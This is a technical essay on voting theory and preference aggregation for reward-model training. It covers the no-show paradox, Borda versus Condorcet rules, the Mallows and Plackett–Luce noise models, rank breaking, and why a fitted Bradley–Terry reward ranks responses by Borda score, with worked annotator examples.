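*Participation* requires that no voter gets a worse result by voting than by staying away. Positional scoring rules satisfy it, apart from complications with ties, because a ballot never gives more points to a response that the voter likes less. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule violates participation, a failure known as the *no-show paradox*.

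The following example shows how it happens under minimax. Eight annotators rank four responses:

- 1 ranks W≻X≻Z≻Y
- 3 rank X≻Z≻Y≻W
- 2 rank Z≻Y≻W≻X
- 2 rank Y≻W≻X≻Z

X's worst defeat is by two votes, against W. Y and Z each have a defeat by four, and W has one by six, so X wins. Two more annotators then both submit the ranking W≻X≻Y≻Z. Their votes widen W's lead over X to four and cut Z's lead over Y to two. Y's worst defeat is now by two votes, so Y wins. Both new annotators prefer X to Y, so they would have got a better result by not voting.

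Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, lowered the number of voters in Moulin's result from 25 to 12. They also found a Condorcet-consistent rule for four candidates that satisfies participation with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the exact threshold. With four candidates, Kemeny can violate participation with as few as four voters and minimax with as few as seven, however they break ties. With three candidates, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order always satisfies participation.

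A stronger version of the no-show paradox appears when voters may rank candidates as equal, as many annotation interfaces allow. *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes* (Duddy, 2013) shows that with ties allowed and at least four candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule has at least one of two flaws: adding a ballot that ranks a candidate first can make that candidate lose, or adding a ballot that ranks a candidate last can make that candidate win.

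Paid annotators have little reason to abstain strategically, so the no-show paradox matters mainly as a fault in how a rule responds to data. A developer who collects a few more honest rankings would expect the result to move toward what those annotators want, or at least not away from it.

### Six more annotators

Suppose six people join the 19 annotators, two with each of the rankings A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B. They put each response first twice, second twice and third twice, which adds six points to its Borda score.

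| | 19 annotators | 25 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Borda totals | B 21, C 20, A 16 | B 27, C 26, A 22 |
| B against C | 9 to 10 | 13 to 12 |
| B against A | 12 to 7 | 14 to 11 |
| C against A | 10 to 9 | 14 to 11 |
| Condorcet winner | C | B |
| Kemeny ranking | C≻B≻A | B≻C≻A |

Borda elects B both times. The Condorcet winner changes from C to B, although the newcomers alone produce a tie among all three responses. This change violates reinforcement, since C is the only winner the two groups share. It does not violate Kemeny's consistency for rankings, because the six newcomers produce a tie between their own three rankings, and C≻B≻A is not one of them.

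By Saari's cancelling argument, Borda gets this right, because a balanced cycle of newcomers should not decide between B and C. The arithmetic shows why Borda is unaffected. With three responses, each head-to-head margin is the sum of two parts. One part is two thirds of the gap in Borda totals, and the other is a cyclic part that is the same all the way round the loop from A to B to C and back:

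| Contest, among the 19 | Margin | From Borda totals | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −5 | −10/3 | −5/3 |
| B over C | −1 | +2/3 | −5/3 |
| C over A | +1 | +8/3 | −5/3 |

Without the cyclic part, B would be ahead of C. Each set of three annotators with the newcomers' rankings adds one vote to every margin in the table without changing the gaps between Borda totals. Adding two sets therefore moves the cyclic part from −5/3 to +1/3, and B overtakes C.

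Defenders of Condorcet methods can give the same reply as before. C led B by one vote, but four of the six new voters prefer B to C, so B now leads. Nobody would find this odd if B and C were the only responses. Treating the six voters as neutral means letting their opinions about A cancel what they said about B and C.

An axiomatic result lends this reply some support. Dasgupta and Maskin show that majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies a list of conditions including unanimity, resistance to strategic voting and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and that it does so whenever the rankings people may hold cannot produce a cycle. The theorem does not settle this case, because the 19 annotators include people with the rankings A≻C≻B, C≻B≻A and B≻A≻C, which could form a cycle.

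*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) appeals to intuition instead, using a vote on colours with the same pattern as Brams and Fishburn's five-voter profile. A majority of voters rank the same colour first, so Borda's choice is harder to defend by pointing to a balanced cycle.

The disagreement is about whether an annotator's view of a third response is evidence about the other two. Maskin's argument about strength of preference implies that it is, on average, when nothing distinguishes the responses in advance.

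Adding these six annotators produces the same margins as removing the six whose rankings form the opposite cycle. The pooled margins therefore show the size of the cyclic part but not whether a balanced group of people produced it. Borda discards the cyclic part in either case.

### How often cycles and disagreements occur

In the benchmark called *impartial culture*, voters rank at random. Three annotators can then rank three responses in 216 equally likely ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) form a cycle. The encyclopedia article *Condorcet paradox* gives a limit of 8.77% as the number of voters grows.

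The chance grows with the number of responses. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, restate a formula from 1971 for the chance that a given one of m responses is the Condorcet winner:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-u^2}\,\big(1 - \Phi(u)\big)^{m-1}\, du,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying by m gives the chance that there is a Condorcet winner at all. By this formula, about 18% of large random profiles have none with four responses, and about 45% have none with nine.

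Real annotators share some opinions, and even a little agreement can make a Condorcet winner likely when there are many annotators. In the Mallows model, a ranking is less likely the further it is from one central order. Caizergues and colleagues note that the probability that the top response in that order is the Condorcet winner approaches 1 as annotators are added.

*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that a Condorcet winner is much rarer under some other distributions than under random voting. For example, if a third of a population holds each of three rankings that form a cycle, a large sample will almost always produce a majority cycle.

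How often Borda elects the Condorcet winner also depends on the model. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (Wilson and Pritchard, 2012) assumes that every possible split of a large electorate among the six rankings of three candidates is equally likely. Under this assumption, one profile in 16 has no Condorcet winner. When there is a Condorcet winner, Borda elects it 91% of the time, plurality 88% and veto 63%.

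*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that the Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score under *strong stochastic transitivity*. Roughly, this condition requires that if a majority prefers y to z, then y does at least as well as z against every other response. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so under this condition its average vote share is at least as high as theirs. The Bradley–Terry model implies the condition, but the 19 annotators' preferences violate it, so no set of rewards could fit their counts.

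Recent preference data contain some cycles, but fewer than random rankings would produce. For *TASTE* (2026), two groups of five professional designers judged images from four AI generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts per criterion. Depending on the criterion, between 6% and 15% of prompts had a cycle in the majority preferences, compared with 21% for random rankings. That is five to 12 of the 80 prompts, so the differences between criteria may be mostly chance. The same analysis of HPSv2, an older set of human image rankings, found cycles in 6% of cases among its four best generators. *TasteRoute* (2026) reports cycles in 7% of its pools of AI-generated videos.

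*TASTE* infers from its low cycle rates that the designers share a weak common taste and do not fall into factions. However, low cycle rates do not rule out factions. If five people split into two camps and everyone in a camp has the same ranking, the larger camp wins every contest, so no cycle can appear however much the camps disagree.

Longer lists can contain more cycles, since seven responses include 35 sets of three that could form a cycle, compared with four sets among four responses. *Close and Sort* (2026) used the JuStRank data, in which automated judges score the outputs of language models. With ten judges and seven models of similar ability, between 29.5% and 40% of profiles were cyclic. These figures describe automated judges, not people.

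*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that a Condorcet winner can exist even when there is a cycle among the other responses, although a profile with no Condorcet winner must contain a cycle if there are no ties. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service.

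Comparisons between whole models look more orderly. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a Condorcet winner among the models in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and in two datasets of generated images and videos. These comparisons combine votes on many prompts, so disagreements over particular prompts can average out. A reward model has to rank responses to a single prompt, so disagreements over that prompt do not average out in this way.

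None of these rates measures how often Borda passes over a Condorcet winner in preference data, because Borda can do so without any cycle, as it does with the 19 annotators. The three datasets in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification* violate transitivity conditions stronger than the existence of a Condorcet winner. We therefore cannot assume that real data has the regularity that would guarantee Borda picks the Condorcet winner, though a violation may just as easily involve responses that were never close to winning.

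## Rankings as noisy readings of one correct order

The founders of voting theory treated disagreement as error about one correct order, which voting was meant to find. The standard account of reward modelling treats disagreement the same way. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls the founders' view "rationalist" and contrasts it with the "relativist" view of most modern social choice theory, which attributes disagreement to differences in preferences or values. When defenders of Borda and Condorcet argue, they usually treat annotators' rankings as preferences and look for a fair compromise.

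The rationalist view is strongest when people share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Young's examples include jurors and central bankers. If each of 100 people is right 60% of the time and they choose a over b by 55 to 45, that split is about 58 times as likely if a is the better option as it is if b is. Many comparisons of model responses also involve a shared goal. Two annotators who prefer different explanations of photosynthesis probably both want an accurate one, and one of them may have missed a mistake. Halpern and colleagues note that methods built on this view have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

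The view also affects how much each person's judgment should count. If annotators differ in accuracy, the best rule for choosing between two options weights each vote by log(p/(1−p)), where p is how often that person is right. In Young's example, a banker who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. If the disagreement were about values, the same weights would only give some people more power than others.

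### The Mallows model

Condorcet proposed a simple model of how such errors arise, now usually named after Mallows, who published on it in 1957. There is one true ranking. An annotator compares every pair of responses and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2. If the answers form a cycle, the annotator starts again. The probability of ending up with ranking σ when the true ranking is σ* is then

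$$P(\sigma \mid \sigma^*) = \frac{\varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\sigma^*)}}{Z}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

where d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At p = 0.6, each extra mistake multiplies the probability by 2/3. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) notes that each response typically lands about 1/(1−φ) places from its true position, which is three places at p = 0.6.

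If annotators err independently, the probabilities of their rankings multiply, so the probability of the profile is proportional to φ raised to the total number of disagreements with the true ranking. The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the Kemeny ranking. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates, and two centuries later Young (1988) gave the general solution in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*.

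Kemeny's ranking, C≻B≻A, disagrees with 25 of the 19 annotators' 57 pairwise judgments, and Borda's, B≻C≻A, disagrees with 26. At p = 0.6, Kemeny's ranking is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to be correct as Borda's.

The most likely ranking does not always start with the response most likely to be best. Young points out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best alternative, and the 19 annotators can illustrate this. B comes first in two possible rankings, which agree with 31 and 30 judgments. C comes first in two others, which agree with 32 and 27. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand, adding up their probabilities gives:

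| Accuracy p | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 16.0% | 43.8% | 40.2% |
| 0.60 | 6.1% | 46.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.5% | 37.4% | 62.0% |

B is the better guess whenever p is below about 0.594, and the best fit to these 19 rankings is a p of about 0.55. When p is close to 1/2, a response's chance of being best depends mainly on the total number of agreements for the rankings that put it first. The totals are 61 for B, 59 for C and 51 for A, which is the Borda order. So even someone who accepts the Mallows model has to decide whether to look for the best ranking or the best response.

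### Voting rules as best guesses

Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, start from the voting rule instead. For each common rule, they ask whether any model of annotators' errors would make the rule's result the most likely truth. They require errors to be independent and to follow the same distribution for every annotator. They show that without the independence requirement, such a model exists for every rule.

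Every positional scoring rule picks the response most likely to be best under some model of annotator noise. Suppose that when w is the best response, the probability of a ranking is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives w. Multiplying across independent annotators gives a probability proportional to 2 raised to w's total score, so the response with the highest score is the most likely to be best. Under this model with Borda points, the 19 rankings are twice as probable if B is best as if C is, and 32 times as probable as if A is. A similar model makes the full ranking by score the most likely correct order.

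The construction also shows what each rule implies about annotators. With three responses, the best one lands in each place with these probabilities:

| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Borda | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Veto | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |

Using a base other than 2 would change the exact numbers but not the pattern. In the plurality model, an annotator who fails to put the best response first is as likely to put it last as second, which is implausible for someone who has read the responses.

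Conitzer and Sandholm use a test based on merging groups to rule out voting rules. If an outcome is the most likely truth given one group's rankings, and also given another's, it must be the most likely truth given both, because the probabilities multiply. Instant runoff fails this test when used to pick a winner. Suppose 3 voters rank C≻A≻B, 4 rank A≻B≻C and 6 rank B≻A≻C. C drops out, and A beats B by 7 to 6. A also wins in a second group that has the same rankings with B and C swapped. But in the merged group A has 8 first places against 9 each for B and C, so A drops out first.

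Instant runoff has a suitable error model if the goal is a full ranking. Copeland, minimax and ranked pairs have none, whether the goal is a full ranking or a winner. A rule has a suitable model for choosing winners essentially when it satisfies reinforcement. No Condorcet-consistent rule does, so Kemeny has a suitable model only for the full ranking.

This counts against Copeland as a way to recover a true order, but not as a way to settle a conflict of values. Using Borda also doesn't commit a developer to the rationalist view, because the same calculation can serve either view. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule maximises voters' total utility, for some way of assigning utilities, exactly when it is a maximum-likelihood estimator for some error model.

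### How many rankings are enough

Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, ask how many rankings a rule needs to recover the true order with high probability under the Mallows model. This is a less demanding standard than being the best estimator for one error model. They prove that Kemeny needs the fewest rankings of any rule. For every rule with pairwise majority consistency, including Copeland and ranked pairs, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of responses, and it cannot grow more slowly for any rule.

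This is because these rules return the true order whenever every pairwise majority agrees with it. A standard probability bound shows that, at p = 0.6, about 330 rankings are enough for 95% confidence with nine responses, and about 400 with 18.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for Borda, in which the number of rankings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Plurality needs exponentially many rankings, because it counts only first places and weak responses rarely come first. At p = 0.75 with ten responses, the ninth-best comes first in about one ranking in 9,800. More accurate annotators make this worse, since they put weak responses first even less often.

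*Learning a Ground Truth Ranking Using Noisy Approval Votes* (Caragiannis and Micha, 2017) shows that recovering the correct order also takes exponentially many annotators when each person is asked to mark a fixed number of responses as acceptable, whatever that number is. Polynomially many annotators are enough if each person is asked to mark a randomly chosen number of responses instead.

With enough data from the Mallows model, Kemeny, Borda and plurality all recover the true order. If people's disagreement is noise of this kind, the choice between the rules depends on how much data and computation each needs. The conflicts between their properties matter in the long run only if some of the disagreement would not average out with more data.

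### The Plackett–Luce model

The Mallows model makes it equally easy to confuse any two neighbours in the true order, whether they are almost identical or far apart in quality. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by giving each response a reward, as the Bradley–Terry model does for pairs. The probability of a full ranking of K responses is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

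Suppose A, B and C have weights e^r of 4, 2 and 1. The annotator picks A first with probability 4/7, then B over C with probability 2/3, so A≻B≻C has probability 8/21. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes an equivalent process, in which the annotator perceives each response's true reward plus an independent random error and sorts the responses by these perceived rewards. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, whose curve is bell-like but lopsided.

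Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the 19 rankings gives the same order as Borda, with B's reward 0.08 above C's and 0.53 above A's. The two methods can disagree, however. When two annotators rank A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A, Borda gives a three-way tie, but the Plackett–Luce fit puts B 0.35 above the other two. If the two annotators instead rank B≻A≻C and C≻A≻B, they produce the same pooled pairwise comparisons as the first two, but the fit gives A the highest reward.

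The fit favours B in the first group because B is never last. When three responses have nearly equal rewards, fitting Plackett–Luce ranks them almost as if first, second and third place earned 1, 2/3 and 0 points, so second place is worth more than under Borda. This weighting is just an efficient use of the rankings if annotators follow the model, but if they have different values, training on whole rankings applies a different voting rule from training on pairs.

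### Splitting rankings into pairs

*Rank breaking* means splitting a ranking into pairs and treating each pair as a separate comparison. Using all K(K−1)/2 pairs from a ranking of K responses gives each response as many wins as it has Borda points. Using only some of the pairs weights the places differently. For example, if only neighbouring places are compared, every response between first and last gets one win and one loss.

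*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) studies which sets of pairs from Plackett–Luce rankings lead to the correct rewards as the number of rankings grows. Using all pairs works, and so does using every pair that includes one of the top k places. Using only pairs of neighbouring places fails unless all the rewards are equal.

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, annotators put A above C four times as often as the reverse, but only 2.75 times as often in rankings where A and C are neighbours. The ratio falls because keeping only neighbours discards the comparison of A with C in every A≻B≻C ranking, and these rankings are a large share of A's wins.

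Partial rankings create another problem. An annotator might name the best response, leave the next three unordered, and then name the fifth. Khetan and Oh explain that weighting all the resulting pairs equally can give wrong rewards even with unlimited data. The only pairs that are safe to use are the wins of a response with a definite place, meaning that every other response is clearly above or below it. All of that response's wins need the same weight. Someone who sorts four responses into two good and two bad therefore provides no safe pairs.

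When a ranking of K responses is split into pairs, Khetan and Oh recommend giving each win by the response in place j a weight of 1/(K−j). In their simulations with lists of each person's top choices, this was as accurate as fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly, and more accurate than equal weights. Splitting into pairs can lose more accuracy with other kinds of data. If each person reports only which response is in place p and which are above and below it, splitting avoids a calculation that grows with (p−1)!, but can increase the error by a factor of about p.

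These weights are designed to estimate a shared reward more accurately, but they can also change which response wins when no shared reward exists. In a full ranking of three responses, they halve the weight of the first response's two wins but not of the second response's win over the third. With the rankings A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A, B therefore beats both A and C by 1 to 1/2, whereas equal weights gave ties.

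InstructGPT's developers trained the reward model on every pair from each ranking. They kept the pairs from one prompt together during training, because the model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs as if they were unrelated. In 2023, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compared splitting rankings into pairs with fitting whole rankings, assuming that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is linear in known features. They proved that both methods converge to the true reward and that fitting whole rankings makes better use of large samples. Direct preference optimization also has a version for whole rankings.

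### Counting wins

The simplest approach ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, without fitting a model. In 2014, Rajkumar and Agarwal proved that this ranking converges to the order given by pairwise majorities under a "low-noise" condition that is more general than the Bradley–Terry model. The condition requires, roughly, that a response that beats another by a majority also has a higher average win rate. The 19 annotators' preferences violate this condition because C beats B but has a lower average win rate.

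Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, drop the condition by changing the target to the order of average win rates, which they try to recover whatever the pairwise probabilities are. They call their method Copeland counting, but it ranks by Borda score because it counts individual comparisons instead of majority contests. Their analysis assumes that comparisons are independent and that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

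Suppose there are n responses, each in about N comparisons, and Δ is the gap in average win rate between the k-th best response and the next best. If Δ is at least 8√(log n / N), counting wins picks the correct top k with an error probability of at most 1/n¹⁴. If Δ is smaller than (1/7)√(log n / N), no method can guarantee an error probability below 1/7. Under both limits, a gap half as large requires four times as many comparisons.

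Shah and Wainwright call counting optimal up to constant factors, but the two limits differ by a factor of 56 in the gap, or about 3,100 in the number of comparisons. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how many annotators to hire. It does show that counting loses little by ignoring the Bradley–Terry model, even when the model is correct.

When the model is correct, the order of average win rates is the true order. For a population that splits like the 19 annotators, counting wins will reliably give B≻C≻A. More data make that result more certain but do not show whether B should win.

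These results assume that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier outcomes. In a *dueling bandit* problem, an algorithm uses earlier results to choose which pair to compare next, so the pairs it compares depend on which winner it is looking for. With the 19 annotators, an algorithm looking for a Condorcet winner can drop A once it is clear that A loses to B, then use its remaining comparisons on B against C. An algorithm looking for the Borda winner must keep comparing both B and C with A, because B's lead depends on beating A by more than C does. Raw win counts also become misleading, since strong responses are mostly compared with each other.

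### What could show that disagreement is not noise

A poorly fitting error model may be a sign that there is no correct order. Azari Soufiani and colleagues tested their methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and attributed the unexpected results to a poor fit of the Plackett–Luce model. Few people would say there is a correct order for sushi. But a poor fit rules out only one error model, and another might fit the same rankings.

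Asking the same person twice is more informative. If everyone were equally accurate and made independent errors each time, people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they had agreed with their own earlier choices 95% of the time, without remembering them, most of the disagreement would have come from lasting differences between people. Self-agreement near 72.6% would point to noise, as would disagreement that grows over a long session. *Aggregation* lists fatigue among the reasons a choice may not reflect a preference.

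A third approach is to look for groups that each have their own order. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that two such groups can never be fully identified from anonymous rankings of three or fewer responses, but can be from rankings of four. Identifying three groups requires rankings of at least six responses. For partial rankings, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that two groups can be identified from lists of each person's top three, or from choices among sets of up to four. *Learning sparse mixtures of rankings from noisy information* (De, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2018) gives algorithms that recover several underlying rankings under the Mallows model and similar models.

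Anonymous pairwise comparisons do not meet these requirements, however many are collected. A developer who records who made each comparison can check whether the same people take the same side across many prompts, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent.

Even a stable group may share a mistake rather than a value. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, point out that social interaction correlates people's votes, and annotators who learn from the same instructions might misread them in the same way. To tell a shared mistake from a shared value, a developer could show both groups the relevant facts and ask again. Their disagreement should shrink if it came from a factual mistake and remain if it came from a difference in values.

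## Why a fitted Bradley–Terry reward ranks by Borda score

Under idealised conditions, the compromise that reward training makes between disagreeing annotators ranks responses by their Borda scores. For a single prompt, the conditions are:

- There is enough data to know the preference probability P(y≻z) for every pair of responses.
- Training can set each response's reward without affecting any other reward.
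- The two responses in a comparison are independent draws from one distribution D, so every response faces the same mix of opponents.

The Borda score is then the chance that a random annotator prefers y to a random opponent:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

If D picks every response equally often, this gives the same order as the ordinary Borda count. When D draws y twice, the comparison counts as a tie. The theorem is that if finite rewards r minimise the logistic loss, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′).

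### The proof

Take a response y and one opponent z, and write t for the reward gap r(y) − r(z). A share P(y≻z) of annotators choose y and the rest choose z, so the pair adds this much to the loss:

$$-P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(t) \;-\; \big(1-P(y \succ z)\big)\log\sigma(-t).$$

The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so as r(y) increases, the first term changes at the rate −P(y≻z)(1 − σ(t)) and the second at the rate (1 − P(y≻z))σ(t). These rates add up to σ(t) − P(y≻z), the predicted share of votes for y minus the actual share.

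At the minimum, the average slope over y's opponents must be zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The fitted model can be wrong about every pair, but it gets each response's average win rate right.

To finish the proof, let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over opponents z, which is the average win rate the model predicts for a response with reward t. Every term rises with t, so f does too. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)) for every response y, a response with a higher reward also has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give the proof in this form.

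The last step works only if the curve always rises. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces the logistic function with a curve that may have flat stretches. The model can then predict an even split between two responses with different rewards, so the paper recommends ranking by predicted Borda score instead of by reward.

The proof also depends on the logistic function specifically, because its slope gives every comparison equal weight. The older Thurstone–Mosteller model uses the normal distribution's curve, and fitting it gives some comparisons more weight than others. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, list a 1963 result that singles out the Bradley–Terry model as the one in which, given how often each pair met, the responses' total wins contain all the information in the data about the rewards.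 They add that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

A finite fit does not always exist. If a response wins all its comparisons, raising its reward always lowers the loss further. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite fit exists when, however we split the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Holliday and colleagues found that 1,320 of the 1,399 profiles in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human preferences, meet this condition. Adding a small penalty on large rewards guarantees a finite fit in the remaining cases. The theorem still holds with this penalty when all pairs are equally common, because the penalty's slope also rises with r(y).

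### Who proved it

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Halpern and colleagues credit Zermelo with the equation that sets predicted win rates equal to actual ones, and note that Bradley and Terry, and later Ford, found it again. Zermelo, Bradley, Terry and Ford all assumed that the model was true, so they treated the equation as a way to estimate real strengths.

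The link to voting came later, when Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) showed in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* that the two methods give the same order for any profile of complete rankings, whether or not the voters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the result for RLHF and extended it to causes of conflicting labels other than differences between people.

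### The rewards for the 19 annotators

If all three pairs are equally common, the fitted rewards for the 19-annotator example are about 0.14 for B, 0.07 for C and −0.21 for A. This is the Borda order, B≻C≻A, although C is the Condorcet winner. The model's predictions differ from the real votes on every pair:

| Preference | Share of annotators | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 63.2% | 58.8% |
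| A over C | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| C over B | 52.6% | 48.2% |

The model predicts that 52% of annotators prefer B to C, when only 47% do. But each response's predicted win rates still have the same average as its actual win rates. For example, B's predicted and actual win rates against A and C both average 55.3%.

All three predictions in the table are too low by 4.4 percentage points, and the three preferences form a loop. The error is the cyclic part of the margins, which came to 5/3 of a vote on each pair and, with 19 people, shifts each vote share by 4.4 points. The fit discards the cyclic part, as the Borda count does.

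Rewards can fit the counts exactly only if every loop of preferences is equally likely in both directions, a rule from 1955 that Hamilton and colleagues describe. For the 19 annotators, multiplying the votes for B over A, A over C and C over B gives 12 × 9 × 10 = 1,080. The opposite direction gives 7 × 10 × 9 = 630, so no rewards fit exactly.

More data would not fix the misfit. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the logistic loss is a constant plus the KL divergence between the real and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it. As data accumulate, the rewards therefore converge to those of the closest Bradley–Terry model, which may still be wrong.

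The misfit is also easy to miss. In a population that splits like the 19 annotators, the best possible rewards give an average loss of 0.684 per comparison, while a model that fits each pair separately would give 0.681. A standard statistical test would need about 500 independent comparisons of these three responses to have an even chance of detecting the difference, and few prompts get that many.

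Pukdee and colleagues also find that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right when the preferred response in each training pair comes from one generator and the rejected response comes independently from another. The fitted reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the first generator's probability of writing a response to the second's. Pairs judged by people need not follow this pattern.

### How the choice of opponents affects the score

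The Borda score in the theorem depends on D, the distribution from which responses are sampled. In RLHF, D is usually a language model, which generates some responses far more often than others. Beating a frequent opponent therefore raises a response's Borda score more than beating a rare one.

This can change the winner. Suppose A makes up a share q of the responses that the generator writes for the 19 annotators. However the rest divides between B and C,

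$$\text{Borda}(B) - \text{Borda}(C) = \frac{5q - 1}{38}.$$

B has the highest reward when q is above one fifth, and C does when q is below it. A never has the highest reward, but its frequency determines which of the other two does. A developer who switched to a better generator that seldom wrote A could reverse the order of B and C without any annotator changing their preferences.

The theorem still holds in that example, because all three responses face the same mix of opponents. It can fail when some pairs get more comparisons than others for any other reason. The fitted model still predicts each response's total number of wins correctly, but the responses face different mixes of opponents, so no single function f turns rewards into win rates. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies public leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, restates the theorem for equal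 numbers of comparisons and warns that it may fail otherwise.

For example, a developer might decide that B against A is settled and spend the remaining budget on the two closer pairs. If B and A are compared a third as often as the other pairs, B and C get equal rewards. If B and A are compared a tenth as often, C gets the highest reward, 0.15 above A's, while B's is 0.09 above A's. The plain Borda order, which gives every opponent equal weight, is still B≻C≻A.

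One remedy is to calculate the Borda score directly. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) includes this as a baseline for ranking language models. The baseline estimates the win rate for each pair, then averages each model's win rates over all opponents, so a pair with a thousand comparisons counts no more than a pair with ten. To avoid extreme estimates, it adds half a win to each side of every pair. A model that has won its only comparison with another gets a win rate of 75%, and two models that have never been compared get 50% each.

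This works for a leaderboard with a short, fixed list of models. It works less well for a reward model's training data, where most pairs of responses are never compared and the added half-wins would outweigh the real votes. Weighting each pair's loss by the inverse of its number of comparisons serves the same purpose, but it gives pairs with few comparisons too much influence, as it does when applied to majority margins.

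### Which voting properties survive

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, ask which voting properties hold for any number of comparisons per pair. Their interest came partly from decisions with high stakes. In one project they cite, researchers asked online workers which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, pooled the answers, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to help set priorities. Noothigattu and colleagues tested four properties:

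| Property | What it requires | Does the fit have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If y wins more comparisons than z, both head to head and against every other response, and also loses fewer to every other response, y's reward is at least as high as z's | Yes |
| Monotonicity | Extra wins for y over z never lower y's reward relative to any other response, and never raise z's | Yes |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majorities all agree with one ranking, the rewards do too | No |
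| Separability | If y has a higher reward than z in each of two datasets, it also has a higher reward in the merged dataset | No |

These results cover a broad class of models that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. They assume that each response has its own free reward parameter, and Pareto efficiency can fail without that assumption.

A fitted Bradley–Terry reward can rank b above a even when a majority prefers a to b. Suppose a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities agree on a≻b≻c, but the fitted rewards are 0.32 for b, 0 for a and −1.26 for c. b's large margin over c raises its reward above a's. The uneven counts don't explain this result, since b also has the highest average win rate when both opponents count equally.

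Noothigattu and colleagues drew random datasets of three responses in which the majorities agree on a ranking, and the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted that ranking in 16.6% of them. The Borda theorem explains this figure. When all pairs are equally common, the fit contradicts the majority ranking exactly when Borda does, which happens in one case out of six if win rates are drawn uniformly between 50% and 100%. Because the datasets are random, the figure does not predict how often the fit will contradict the majorities of real annotators.

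The failure of separability is more surprising, because the Borda count satisfies reinforcement, a closely related property. Separability fails because some pairs are compared more often than others. In one of the paper's examples, a beats c by 6 to 4 in each of two datasets. In addition, c beats b by 100 to 1 in the first dataset, and b beats a by 100 to 1 in the second. Either dataset alone gives a higher reward to a than to c. In the merged data, c's reward is about 3.9 above a's, even though a still beats c by 12 to 8.

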